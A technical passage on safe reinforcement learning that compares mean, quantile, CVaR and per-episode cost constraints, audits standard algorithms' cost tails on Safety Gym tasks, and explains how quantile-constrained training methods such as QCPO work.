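In data from such a task, one step accounts for most of the cost of a bad episode. The agent does not observe the guard, so sorting episodes by its observations would not explain the bad ones. The evaluator has to record whether the simulator placed a guard in each episode. Short tests can also miss the problem. If a guard appears in 10% of episodes, a test of ten episodes will contain no guard about a third of the time.

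*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) describes a similar trap in Safety Gym, where a large hazard between the start and the goal penalises the robot with a probability of only 5%. A robot can cross the hazard without being penalised, so the episode appears safe. An evaluator should therefore log entries into the hazard as well as penalties.

An event that is rare at each step may still occur in nearly every episode. McCarthy and colleagues also tested SAC-Lagrangian on keeping the rooms of a simulated building comfortable during power cuts. Each episode lasts 720 steps, or one month, and the probability of a cut is about 10% at each step. The worst 5% of months had an average cost of 861, only 11% above the overall mean of 773, because most of the random variation averages out over so many steps.

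### An audit of five standard algorithms

In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming reported how far these tails extend for five standard algorithms that constrain the mean. Besides PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, they tested TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a trust region with a multiplier, and FOCOPS, which computes the best action probabilities within a trust region and then fits the network to them. They used the tasks PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and PointButton1 with a budget of 25, and ran each final policy for 100 test episodes.

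They did not run every algorithm on every task, and the number of training runs varied from one to four. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula for the remaining 90% of episodes to their averages.

| Algorithm and task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR (ε = 0.1) | Mean cost of the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
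| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| FOCOPS, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| FOCOPS, PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

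The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. However, eight of the nine combinations also exceeded the limit on mean cost, so an ordinary benchmark would have flagged them. In seven of those eight, the mean would still be over budget without the worst tenth of episodes, so the violations are not confined to the tail. The exception is SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2, whose remaining episodes had a mean cost of only 6, although this result comes from a single training run.

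CPO on PointGoal1 is the only combination in the table that is safe on average and unsafe in the tail. A second experiment by the same researchers found another case among the standard algorithms, SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1, which had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76. Policies from both algorithms earned very little reward, with returns of 2.9 for CPO and about 0 for SAC-Lagrangian. Their mean costs were probably low partly because they did little of the task.

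The CPO result also varies between studies. With the same task and budget, Eckel and colleagues trained CPO for ten times as many steps and found a mean cost of 42.6 and a return of about −0.4. The worst half of their test episodes had a mean cost of 85.2, twice the overall mean, so the other half had zero cost. Ji and colleagues reported a mean cost of 27.4 and a return of 20.5. Both groups used only about ten test episodes, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

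The audit has no navigation policies that both do the task well and meet the limit on the mean, though these are the policies a designer would most like to know about. Ji and colleagues reported one candidate, TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, with a return of 19.0 and a mean cost of 22.9. But they published only averages, so the tail of its cost distribution is unknown. On simpler tasks, the policies that Jung and colleagues trained met their mean limit with a high return, but about 35% of their episodes went over budget. That is a serious failure, but the violations are spread over too many episodes to count as concentrated.

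### Ratios by task and costs within an episode

Tetteh and Fleming also compared the tail and mean of the cost on eight tasks. They did this for SAC-Lagrangian and for their own algorithm, OQ-SAC, which penalises the predicted tail of the cost.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian: mean cost | SAC-Lagrangian: CVaR/mean | OQ-SAC: mean cost | OQ-SAC: CVaR/mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 55 | 8.6 | 58 | 6.2 |
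| PointButton1 | 45 | 5.4 | 99 | 4.0 |
| CarButton1 | 49 | 6.8 | 88 | 5.3 |
| PointPush1 | 8 | 9.5 | 20 | 10.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 308 | 1.9 | 0 | – |
| Hopper | 70 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| Ant | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Walker2d | 1.6 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |

On PointPush1, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204, so it was also safe on average and unsafe in the tail. The ratio of CVaR to mean is 10.2, which exceeds the theoretical maximum of 10 only because of rounding. Nearly all the cost therefore came from the worst tenth of episodes.

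The ratio alone doesn't indicate how safe a policy is. On Hopper, OQ-SAC has a ratio of 10, but the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes (CVaR) is only 1.0. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian has a ratio of 1.9, but its CVaR is 597. Its ratio is low because high-cost episodes are common. If a share p of episodes all have the same cost and the rest have none, the ratio is 1/p for any p of at least 0.1, so it can't be high when 43% of episodes have very high costs.

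To see when costs arise, Tetteh and Fleming plotted the running total of cost over 40 episodes for one OQ-SAC policy per task. On a plot like this, a rare event with a large cost appears as one jump, repeated brief contacts as a series of steps, and a stuck robot as a long, steady climb. In the worst navigation episodes, the cost built up over substantial parts of the episode. On the velocity tasks, it stayed near zero.

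In navigation, each type of violation adds at most 1 to the cost per step, so an episode cost of 400 takes hundreds of violations. Rare single events are therefore unlikely to explain the tails. The robots may have been stuck, or they may have driven through hazards repeatedly. Measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps would help distinguish these cases. The plots show only OQ-SAC, and the five standard algorithms may behave differently.

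### Checking a trained policy

An evaluator can look for concentrated violations in four steps.

1. **Log the total cost of every test episode.** The total should be undiscounted, and the log should also hold the random seed, the episode length, the longest unsafe run and the largest cost of a single step. Episode length matters because a robot that falls over early may have a low cost only because it had little time to incur one. Averages are not enough: for some of their training runs, Tetteh and Fleming could not calculate CVaR because the software had not logged the costs of single episodes.

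2. **Plot the distribution separately for each training run.** The costs should be unclipped. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, replace C with min(C/d, 1), which suits their aim of treating all violations alike. On a plot, however, this puts episodes that cost 26 and 400 in the same bar and creates a spike at the budget that a reader could mistake for a second mode. A mean and standard deviation can't replace the plot either. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a normal distribution fitted the high end of the costs poorly.

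3. **Report the mean, the violation rate and CVaR together.** In a test of OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 with a single training run per setting, Tetteh and Fleming found that 90% of episodes were within budget with one hazard on the floor and 94% with two. CVaR was 41 with one hazard but 116 with two. From these figures, the six violations in the two-hazard test must have cost between 177 and 194 on average. The violation rate alone would have favoured the policy with the much worse tail.

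4. **Split the episodes by starting condition.** The condition might be the number of hazards near the direct route, the presence of a guard or, for a language model, the type of prompt. The evaluator should then run the expensive seeds again, with small changes to the robot's starting position or actions. If they stay expensive, the starting condition probably matters, and if their costs vary widely, the timing of events is a likelier cause. Anyone who tries many ways of splitting 100 episodes will find some that seem to matter by chance, so a suspected condition needs a second test on new seeds.

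## Choosing between a quantile, a tail average and a limit on every episode

In the earlier two-route example, the safe route has a return of 1 and no cost, and the risky route has a return of 10 and a cost of 100. The mean return is 1 + 9p if the robot takes the risky route with probability p, so the best policy uses the largest p that the limit permits. With a budget of 25, that is 25% under a mean limit. For ε = 0.1, the alternatives work out as follows:

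- **Quantile constraint.** Every risky episode exceeds the budget, so the violation probability is p. The robot can take the risky route in 10% of episodes, for a mean return of 1.9.
- **CVaR limit.** As long as p is at most 0.1, all the risky episodes belong to the worst tenth. The average cost of that tenth is 100p/0.1 = 1,000p, which has to be at most 25. The robot can take the risky route in 2.5% of episodes, for a mean return of 1.225.
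- **Limit on every episode.** The robot can never take the risky route, and its return is 1.

The CVaR limit gives the same answer here as a mean limit of εd = 2.5, because the safe route has zero cost and so the worst tenth of episodes contains all of the cost. When ordinary episodes also have a cost, the CVaR limit is looser than the mean limit.

The calculation depends on the integral definition of CVaR. Jung and colleagues use a different formula, the mean of C given that C is at least the quantile. At p = 0.025 the 0.9-quantile is 0, so their formula averages over all episodes and gives 2.5. Even at p = 0.1 it gives only 10, so a designer who applied it to this task would permit as many violations as under the quantile constraint. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* explains that CVaR instead "splits the atom" of probability at the quantile. The worst tenth then consists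 of the 2.5% of episodes with C = 100 and another 7.5% taken from those with C = 0, which gives 0.25 · 100 + 0.75 · 0 = 25.

To take the risky route in exactly 10% of episodes, the robot can pick one deterministic policy at random before its first action and follow it to the end. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) calls this a mixed policy. Randomising at every step can have a different result. Suppose a task has an early and a late shortcut, each with a cost of 20, and the budget is 25. A policy that takes only one of them never exceeds the budget. A policy that tosses a coin at each shortcut still has a mean cost of 20, but in a quarter of its episodes it takes both, for a cost of 40. Blending the action probabilities of two compliant policies can therefore produce a policy that breaks the limit. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with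 Bellman Distributional Certificates*, list this nonconvexity among the reasons why limits on the violation probability are hard to work with.

### Raising the cost of the risky route

Suppose the risky route costs 10,000 instead of 100. The table shows how often each limit permits it.

| Limit (d = 25, ε = 0.1) | Risky route costs 100 | Mean return | Risky route costs 10,000 | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
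| Mean | 25% | 3.25 | 0.25% | 1.02 |
| Quantile | 10% | 1.9 | 10% | 1.9 |
| CVaR | 2.5% | 1.225 | 0.025% | 1.002 |
| Every episode | 0% | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The quantile constraint permits as many risky episodes as before, although each is now a hundred times worse. The mean cost of the best policy rises from 10 to 1,000, which is 40 times the budget. A quantile constraint is therefore not always stricter than an expectation constraint. If the risky route has a cost K above the budget, the expectation constraint permits it in a share 25/K of episodes, which is below 10% when K exceeds 250. In general, the expectation constraint is stricter in this task when a violation costs more than d/ε.

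### Why a CVaR limit is stricter than a quantile limit

The rule that a CVaR limit implies the quantile limit has a short proof. The quantile function q(u) never falls as u rises, so every value between u = 1−ε and u = 1 is at least q(1−ε). CVaR is the average of those values, and therefore

q(1−ε) ≤ (1/ε) · ∫ q(u) du (u from 1−ε to 1) = CVaR.

If CVaR is at most d, so is the quantile. The converse is false. In the two-route example with p = 0.1, the 0.9-quantile is 0 but CVaR is 100.

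A CVaR limit also restricts how often larger overruns can occur. Take any cost level x above the budget, and suppose a share s of episodes exceeds it. These episodes all belong to the worst tenth, so they alone contribute at least s · x/ε to CVaR. With CVaR at most d,

P(C > x) ≤ εd/x.

For d = 25 and ε = 0.1, a tail-average constraint allows at most 2.5% of episodes to cost more than 100 and at most 0.25% to cost more than 1,000. A quantile constraint allows up to 10% in both cases.

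Because of this relation, a designer who needs only a quantile limit can use an algorithm for CVaR limits, but it will rule out some policies that meet the quantile limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a third set of policies, those that pass a test based on the mean and variance of the cost. This set lies inside the set that meets the CVaR limit.

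### Violation rates and CVaR with different numbers of hazards

Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC policies with up to 16 hazards, using one seed and the same multiplier throughout. The earlier comparison of one and two hazards comes from this series. The full series shows how far the two measures can disagree on trained policies.

| Hazards | Episodes within budget | CVaR (ε = 0.1) | CVaR as a multiple of d | Return, all episodes | Return, episodes within budget |
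|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40.9 | 1.6 | 27.9 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 94% | 116.2 | 4.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 62% | 82.3 | 3.3 | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| 8 | 34% | 176.9 | 7.1 | 26.8 | 27.7 |
| 16 | 63% | 397.2 | 15.9 | 6.8 | 4.9 |

With one hazard, the policy did the task well and 90 of its 100 episodes stayed within budget, which is just enough for a quantile constraint with ε = 0.1. The ten violations were the ten worst episodes, so their average cost, 40.9, is the CVaR. An operator who can tolerate an occasional overrun of about 16 would accept this policy, but it fails a CVaR limit of 25.

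The two-hazard policy had the lowest violation rate in the table but was useless, since its return was slightly negative. The four-hazard policy went over budget six times as often but had a lower CVaR. The order of the last two rows also depends on the measure. The 16-hazard policy stayed within budget nearly twice as often as the eight-hazard one, but its CVaR was more than twice as high.

In the two-route example, violations increase the return, but with eight hazards, episodes over budget had an average return of about 26, slightly less than those within budget. With 16 hazards, episodes over budget averaged about 10, twice as much as those within budget. One seed per row is too few to tell whether any of these patterns would recur, and the anomaly at two hazards may come from a single failed training run.

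### Insurance premiums and accident rates

Jung and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what the operator needs to know. An insurance company setting a premium prefers CVaR, whereas a company developing a self-driving car needs a quantile to guarantee a limit on the probability of accidents. This makes sense because an insurer pays in proportion to the loss, while the car company's guarantee covers only how often accidents happen.

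The car example works only if the accidents are similar in severity. If a scraped bumper and a fatal crash both exceed the budget, a quantile constraint would let training replace scrapes with the same number of fatal crashes. A designer can prevent this by setting a separate limit for serious crashes, with its own cost function and a much smaller ε.

*Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* calls CVaR the more consistent measure of risk, and a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, lists among its advantages that it measures dangers beyond the quantile. This is a strong objection to quantiles when the size of the costs above the budget reflects the amount of harm. In many benchmarks it reflects harm rather poorly. A hazard in Safety Gym costs 1 per step, so CVaR treats one episode with 400 steps in a hazard like four episodes with 100 steps each. If a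 real hazard did its damage on entry, a robot stuck inside it would have a very high CVaR even though the damage happened only once. With a quantile constraint, the designer has to decide which episodes count as violations but not how much worse one violation is than another.

### Sharing a budget between components

Another objection to quantiles is that they are not subadditive, meaning that the risk of two losses together can exceed the sum of their separate risks. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out subadditivity as one of four properties that a measure of risk should have. Quantiles have the other three, which are that a larger loss never has a lower risk, doubling every loss doubles the risk, and adding a fixed amount to every loss raises the risk by that amount.

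The failure matters when engineers divide a budget. Suppose one team builds a robot's base and another builds its arm, and each gets half of the budget of 25. Each component independently incurs a cost of 30 in 8% of episodes and no cost in the rest. Each therefore exceeds its 12.5 in 8% of episodes and passes a quantile test with ε = 0.1. The complete robot exceeds 25 whenever either component incurs the cost of 30, which happens in 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, of episodes, so it fails the same test.

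CVaR would have revealed the problem, because each component has a CVaR of 24. It is also subadditive, meaning that the CVaR of the total is at most the sum of the components' CVaRs. This is because, in the worst tenth of episodes for the whole robot, the average cost of the base can't exceed its average in its own worst tenth, and the same holds for the arm. So if each component's CVaR is at most 12.5, the total's is at most 25.

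Teams that prefer quantiles can divide ε as well as d between the two components. The robot's total cost can exceed its budget of 25 only if at least one component exceeds 12.5. If each component exceeds 12.5 in at most 5% of episodes, the total exceeds 25 in at most 10%, whether or not the failures are independent. The objection matters little for a single robot with a single cost total, because nobody needs to add quantiles.

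### What happens after the budget is spent

Suppose a robot has reached a cost of 26 after 200 of its 1,000 steps. The episode is already a violation, so spending the other 800 steps in hazards, for a total cost of 826, would not change the violation probability. Under a quantile constraint alone, the best policy from this point on is to maximise reward and ignore cost.

Lu and Yi compute the probability of a violation for every combination of state, time and remaining budget. Once the budget runs out, they set its remaining value to −1 to mark failure, however large the overrun. The probability of a violation is then 1 for every action, so only reward can distinguish one action from another.

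If the cost of one of the ten worst episodes in a test of 100 rises by 1, the mean rises by 0.01 and CVaR for ε = 0.1 rises by 0.1. But the violation rate does not change if that episode was already over budget.

Many trained policies do not observe their running cost, so they can't switch to reckless behavior when it exceeds the budget. The best policy requires the remaining budget in the state, but adding it also makes this switch possible.

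The same constraint can make it worthwhile to fail on purpose. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely in at least 60% of runs while using as little energy as possible. The standard solution sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy and took a long, safe route the rest of the time. When they minimised only the energy used in successful runs, the average for those runs over 1,000 simulations fell from 21.8 units to 19.7.

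The smallest example has two actions. One uses no energy and always fails, and the other uses one unit and succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25%, the standard solution picks each action with probability one half and succeeds in 25% of runs. With the revised objective, the robot can always choose the second action and succeed in 50% of runs. A successful run uses one unit of energy in either case.

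Schmid and colleagues recommend their objective for irreversible violations. An airline gains nothing from the fuel saved by a plane that crashed, so that saving should not count in a policy's favour. But letting an office reach 26 °C instead of 23 °C on a summer day does save useful energy, and it is reasonable to trade some comfort for that. The drawback of their objective is that failed runs may use a lot of energy.

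In the two-route example, the corresponding change is to count the return only from episodes within budget. The mean counted return is then 1 − p, which is highest when the robot never takes the risky route. If the robot exceeds the budget by accident, it gains nothing by driving through hazards for extra reward, but it still has no reason to keep further cost low.

### Combining limits

A designer can keep the quantile constraint and add a limit that responds to severity, most simply an expectation constraint. With an added mean limit of 25, the robot can take the risky route in 10% of episodes if the route costs 100, because the quantile constraint is stricter there, but in only 0.25% if it costs 10,000, because the mean limit is then stricter.

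The added mean limit discourages further cost after a breach only if it restricts the policy. When the risky route costs 100, the best policy under the quantile constraint has a mean cost of 10, so the mean limit of 25 is slack. Its Lagrange multiplier is then 0, and further cost after a breach still carries no penalty. The designer would have to lower the mean limit until it restricts the policy, or subtract a small fixed penalty from the reward for every unit of cost. This penalty doesn't have to enforce the violation limit, so its exact size matters less than in a method that relies on penalties alone.

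Another option is to combine the quantile constraint with a looser CVaR limit. Suppose at most 10% of episodes may exceed a cost of 25, and the worst tenth may have an average cost of at most 50. A risky route with a cost of 100 can then be taken in 5% of episodes, which gives a mean return of 1.45, compared with 1.9 under the quantile constraint alone and 1.225 under the original CVaR limit. The designer can set separate limits on how often high costs occur and how large they are, but has to justify both numbers.

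Several quantile constraints can also be combined, for example by allowing at most 10% of episodes to have a cost above 25, at most 1% above 100 and at most 0.1% above 400. The constraint at 100 then discourages a robot that has just passed 25 from accumulating much more cost. Nothing discourages further cost above the highest threshold, so that threshold should be near the largest cost the task can produce. Setting a threshold at every cost level limits the whole distribution, which is known as a stochastic dominance constraint. Each extra threshold adds a multiplier to tune and a rarer event to estimate.

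### Total cost or leaving a safe set

All the limits so far apply to the total cost of an episode. For many machines, it is more natural to limit the probability that the system ever leaves a set of safe states. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as (1−ε)-safe if the probability of staying in the safe set for the whole episode is at least 1−ε. This is a quantile constraint with a budget of 0 if each step outside the set has a cost of 1.

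What should count as a violation depends on how the harm arises. A fall or a collision does its damage at once, so the first unsafe step should count. Under a budget of 25 unsafe steps, a robot could touch a person on 25 steps and the episode would still comply. Noise, heat and radiation do harm as exposure builds up, so a budget on total exposure is more suitable because it allows brief exposure.

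Mestres and colleagues trained a walking controller for a humanoid robot whose safe set requires the robot's base to stay at least 0.67 m above the ground, its roll and pitch to stay within fixed angles, and its centre of pressure to stay inside the area that its feet support. They limited the expected number of unsafe steps, which is a stricter condition by Markov's inequality, because directly limiting the probability of leaving the safe set tended to stall learning.

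Discounting can greatly weaken the resulting guarantee. Mestres and colleagues prove that with a discount factor γ the bound on the violation probability grows from ε to κε, where, for an episode of N steps,

κ = (1/N) · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᴺ⁻¹).

Their humanoid makes 50 decisions per second in episodes of ten seconds, or 500 steps. With γ = 0.99, a common value, κ is about 30, so a target of 1% would guarantee only that at most 30% of episodes are unsafe. Dividing the allowance per step by κ restores the original guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative.

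Chen and Paternain propose a constraint that falls between limiting unsafe steps and limiting unsafe episodes. Among all windows of w consecutive steps, the expected number that contain an unsafe step must be at most ε. This limits the expected number of unsafe steps when w = 1, and the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step when one window covers the whole episode. They prove that satisfying the constraint with any window length keeps that probability at most ε.

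However, longer windows do not always make their condition looser. If w = 10, one isolated unsafe step in the middle of a long episode makes ten windows unsafe, so the condition would permit such a step in only ε/10 of episodes, whereas the limit on unsafe steps would permit it in a fraction ε of them. Their algorithm avoids this extra strictness by adjusting λ according to the share of fully safe episodes and using the windows only to shape the reward.

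### Keeping every episode within budget

The strictest limit requires C ≤ d with probability 1 ("almost surely"). In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) turn this requirement into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They add the remaining budget z to the state, where z starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. The robot gets its normal reward while z is at least 0, and a fixed penalty n instead at each step once z is negative. Sootla and colleagues prove that as n grows, the best achievable value approaches that of the problem in which no episode may exceed the budget.

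Wachi and colleagues show that, because costs are never negative, an episode stays within its budget exactly when the cost of each step is at most the budget remaining at that point. The limit on the whole episode can therefore be checked at every step, and a controller that knows an action's cost in advance can reject any action that would exceed the remaining budget.

A limit on every episode need not reduce the return. In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, until the agent goes right. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the mean damage is limited to 5, one optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies have a mean return of 5, but the second exceeds 5 units of damage in (5/6)⁶, or about 33%,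 of episodes. The agent can avoid these violations without losing reward if it keeps count of its damage.

Sootla and colleagues found a similar problem with mean limits in a simulated double pendulum. Policies trained with CPO or a Lagrangian algorithm met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their method had the best overall result. When they removed the remaining budget from the state, the policy left part of the budget unused and did worse at the task.

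With a finite penalty, a policy may still breach the limit if the breach is unlikely enough or brings enough reward. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying costs on the double pendulum, but there were more at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. In Safety Gym, a few episodes still went over budget. Most episodes earned as much as under a Lagrangian algorithm, but a few had very low returns, apparently because the policy gave safety priority over reward. Tetteh and Fleming tried four settings of a similar method on the standard PointGoal1 task and found that stronger penalties reduced the return towards zero without bringing the tail within budget.

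The method does not give the robot an incentive to limit cost after a breach either. Once z is negative it never recovers, and the penalty is n per step whether or not the robot is in a hazard. An early breach is worse than a late one because more penalised steps follow, but further cost after the breach does not change the penalty. A penalty that grew with the overrun would provide that incentive.

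In some environments, no policy can keep every episode within budget, so a problem that requires this has no solution. This happens when a moving obstacle can trap the robot or a random layout can surround it with hazards. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement can be too restrictive. They also tried approximating it with a CVaR limit on the worst 1% of episodes, and found that a significant number of outliers could remain.

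### Matching the limit to the task

Wachi and colleagues advise choosing a constraint based on the level of safety the problem requires. The form the harm takes also matters, as the following cases show.

| Situation | Suitable limit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use or wear that averages out over many episodes | Mean | Single episodes can be very expensive |
| A promise that at most a given share of runs fails, with failures of similar severity | Quantile | No reason for restraint after a breach |
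| Overruns that differ widely in size, with costs on a meaningful scale | CVaR | Rules out policies with frequent but small overruns |
| Frequency and severity both matter, with separate tolerances | Quantile with a mean limit, or with a CVaR limit that has a larger budget | Two numbers to justify and two multipliers to tune |
| Falls, collisions and other harm done at the first unsafe step | Probability of ever leaving a safe set | One brief contact and a long series of them count the same |
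| Irreversible failure that would save energy or raise the return | Probability of leaving a safe set, with only successful runs counted in the objective | Failed runs may be very wasteful |
| Several components that share one budget | CVaR for each component, or quantiles with both d and ε divided | Conservative if the components rarely fail together |
| A fixed allowance, such as battery charge, that the controller can measure and control | Every episode, with the remaining budget in the state | No solution if chance alone can exhaust the allowance |

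## Training a policy under a quantile constraint

Lagrangian training carries over to a quantile constraint with one change to the expression it maximises. The quantile takes the place of the mean:

E[R] − λ(q(1−ε) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The rule for λ needs only the same substitution. The policy update is harder because it requires the gradient of the quantile, which is the rate at which the quantile changes with each parameter of the policy network.

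### The gradient of a quantile

Write F(x) = P(C ≤ x) for the share of episodes that cost at most x, and suppose for now that F is smooth, with density f(x). The quantile q then satisfies F(q) = 1−ε for every setting θ of the network's parameters. A small change in θ affects F(q) in two ways. It shifts the distribution, which changes F at the old value of q, and it moves q itself, which changes F by the density times the distance moved. The two effects have to cancel, so

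∇q = −∇F(q)/f(q),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and ∇F(q) treats q as a fixed number. If a change in the policy brings more episodes below q, the quantile falls. It falls further when few episodes have costs near q, because it then has to travel further to restore the balance.

A program can estimate the numerator from ordinary episodes. For each episode, let S be the sum over its steps of ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ), the direction in parameter space that makes the episode's actions more likely. Then ∇F(q) is the average of S · 1{C ≤ q}, where the indicator 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average of S over all episodes is zero, because probabilities always sum to one. Episodes above q therefore contribute exactly the opposite of those at or below it, and

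∇q = E[S · 1{C > q}]/f(q).

Training lowers the quantile by moving against this gradient, which makes the actions in episodes with costs above q less likely. In the earlier list of ten episodes, the 0.8-quantile is 20, so the update penalises the episodes with costs of 40 and 90 equally.

The density in the denominator is much harder to estimate. Suppose C has an exponential distribution and its 0.9-quantile is 15. The density there is about 0.015, so a batch of 100 episodes contains on average one or two with a cost within half a unit of 15. Sometimes it contains none, and the estimate divides by zero. A wider window includes more episodes, but the density falls almost fivefold between 10 and 20, so the window averages over quite different values. If C takes only whole-number values, it has no density.

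Li and colleagues leave out the density. Because the density is positive, omitting it changes the length of the quantile's gradient but not its direction. Jiang, Peng and Hu had already studied a related problem without a constraint in *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where the policy maximises a quantile of the return.

### What the missing density does to λ

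If λ is the correct multiplier for the original expression, the simplified update, which omits the density f(q), needs a multiplier of λ/f(q) to balance reward and cost. In the exponential example, this is 65 times λ for ε = 0.1, and 100 times λ for ε = 0.05 with the 0.95-quantile at 15.

The original λ is the extra return from loosening the budget by one unit of cost, whereas λ/f(q) is the extra return per unit of violation probability. If one more unit of budget would bring 0.2 more return, the multiplier settles near 13 when training with ε = 0.1, and raising ε from 0.10 to 0.11 would bring about 0.13 more return. A designer who reads the final multiplier as the extra return per unit of cost would overestimate it by a factor of 65. The density f(q) also changes with the policy, so the value that the multiplier should reach shifts during training.

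Because it leaves out the density, the method still works when costs are whole numbers. In the two-route example, the 0.9-quantile is 0 while the robot takes the risky route in at most 10% of episodes, and jumps to 100 above that. Its true gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so it could not guide changes to the policy. But the probability of a cost above any level between 0 and 100 changes smoothly with the policy.

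When the constraint is just satisfied, q equals d, so penalising episodes with C > q is the same as penalising those with C > d. The simplified update then matches that of an expectation constraint whose cost is 1 if an episode exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. The two methods differ earlier in training, when most episodes may be over budget. In that case, with ε = 0.1, an indicator based on q penalises only the worst tenth of episodes, while one based on d penalises every episode over budget.

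### An early method that used whole episodes

In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2018), Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues had already trained policies under limits on CVaR and on the violation probability. Their method runs a batch of complete episodes and computes one policy update from the episode totals. The method is simple, needs no model of the cost distribution, and has a proof of convergence. Jung and colleagues and Li and colleagues both object that collecting many episodes for a single update takes too much data.

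Both groups build on PPO, which reuses each batch for several updates. Jung and colleagues also replace the episode total with predictions for single states, which lets them estimate how much each step raised the quantile.

### QCPO: writing the quantile as an expectation

Jung and colleagues call their algorithm Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO). It starts from a relation between the quantile at one state and the quantiles at the states that follow. Write q(s) for the (1−ε)-quantile of the cost still to come from state s. For mean costs, the Bellman equation makes the average of c + γJ(s′) − J(s) zero. For quantiles, a weighted average is approximately zero:

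E[μ · (c + γq(s′) − q(s))] ≈ 0.

The weight μ depends on how likely the rest of the episode is to make the total cost starting from s equal exactly q(s). After a step with cost c, this requires the cost from s′ to be (q(s) − c)/γ. The weight is the density of that cost at s′, divided by the product of γ and the density of q(s) at s, and it averages 1.

For example, a robot at a junction turns left or right with equal probability, turning adds no cost, and there is no discounting. The remaining cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 20 on the left and between 0 and 40 on the right. The medians of the two routes are 10 and 20, which average 15, but the true median at the junction is 13.3. Near that value, the probability density of the cost is twice as high on the left as on the right, so the weights are 4/3 and 2/3. The weighted average of the medians is ½ · (4/3 · 10 + 2/3 · 20) = 13.3,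 which equals the true median.

The relation is less accurate in the tail. The true 0.9-quantile at the junction is 32. The left route's cost never reaches 32, so the relation gives that route a weight of 0 and the right route a weight of 2. Its estimate is therefore the right route's own 0.9-quantile, 36. The error arises because the relation treats each route's F as a straight line near the quantile. In a tail where the density falls as the cost rises, F flattens out, so the relation overestimates the quantile.

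The next step rearranges the weighted relation into an ordinary expectation. Jung and colleagues define an added cost

c̃ = (μ − 1) · (c + γq(s′)),

so that the quantile at the start of the episode is approximately the expected discounted sum of c + c̃. A policy gradient can handle a sum of this kind. However, c̃ depends on the policy, so an update has to hold it fixed at its value under the old policy and stay close to that policy, as PPO does anyway.

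The junction example shows a flaw in this step. The added cost is 3.3 for the left turn and −6.7 for the right, which brings both routes to a total of 13.3. With these additions held fixed, turning left more often doesn't change the expected total cost. But if the robot turns left with probability p, the true median is 20/(1+p), so turning left more often would lower it. The proof assumes that c̃ changes by at most a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. For small policy changes, that divergence shrinks with the square of the change, so c̃ can satisfy the bound everywhere only if it doesn't depend on the policy.

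The implementation avoids the problem by using the weighted error μ · (c + γq(s′) − q(s)) as the cost advantage. This is −4.4 for the left turn and 4.4 for the right one, and the difference, −8.9, equals the rate at which the median changes with p at p = ½. Jung and colleagues justify this formula by showing that it has the same average as the theoretical one under the old policy. But a policy gradient depends on the differences between actions, so the implementation is better justified than the theorem behind it.

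### The quantile critic and the Weibull tail

One round of QCPO training has five steps.

1. The robot collects 12,000 steps, or 12 full episodes.
2. A quantile critic with 25 values, at levels 0.02, 0.06 and so on up to 0.98, learns the distribution of the cost still to come from each state. An ordinary critic learns the expected reward.
3. Two further networks fit a Weibull distribution to the eight highest of the 25 values, which cover levels 0.70 to 0.98. This provides the densities for the weight μ.
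4. PPO updates the policy with the reward advantage minus λ times the weighted quantile error.
5. The multiplier changes by 0.1 · (q̂ − d), stopping at zero, where q̂ is the quantile of the total costs of 100 episodes.

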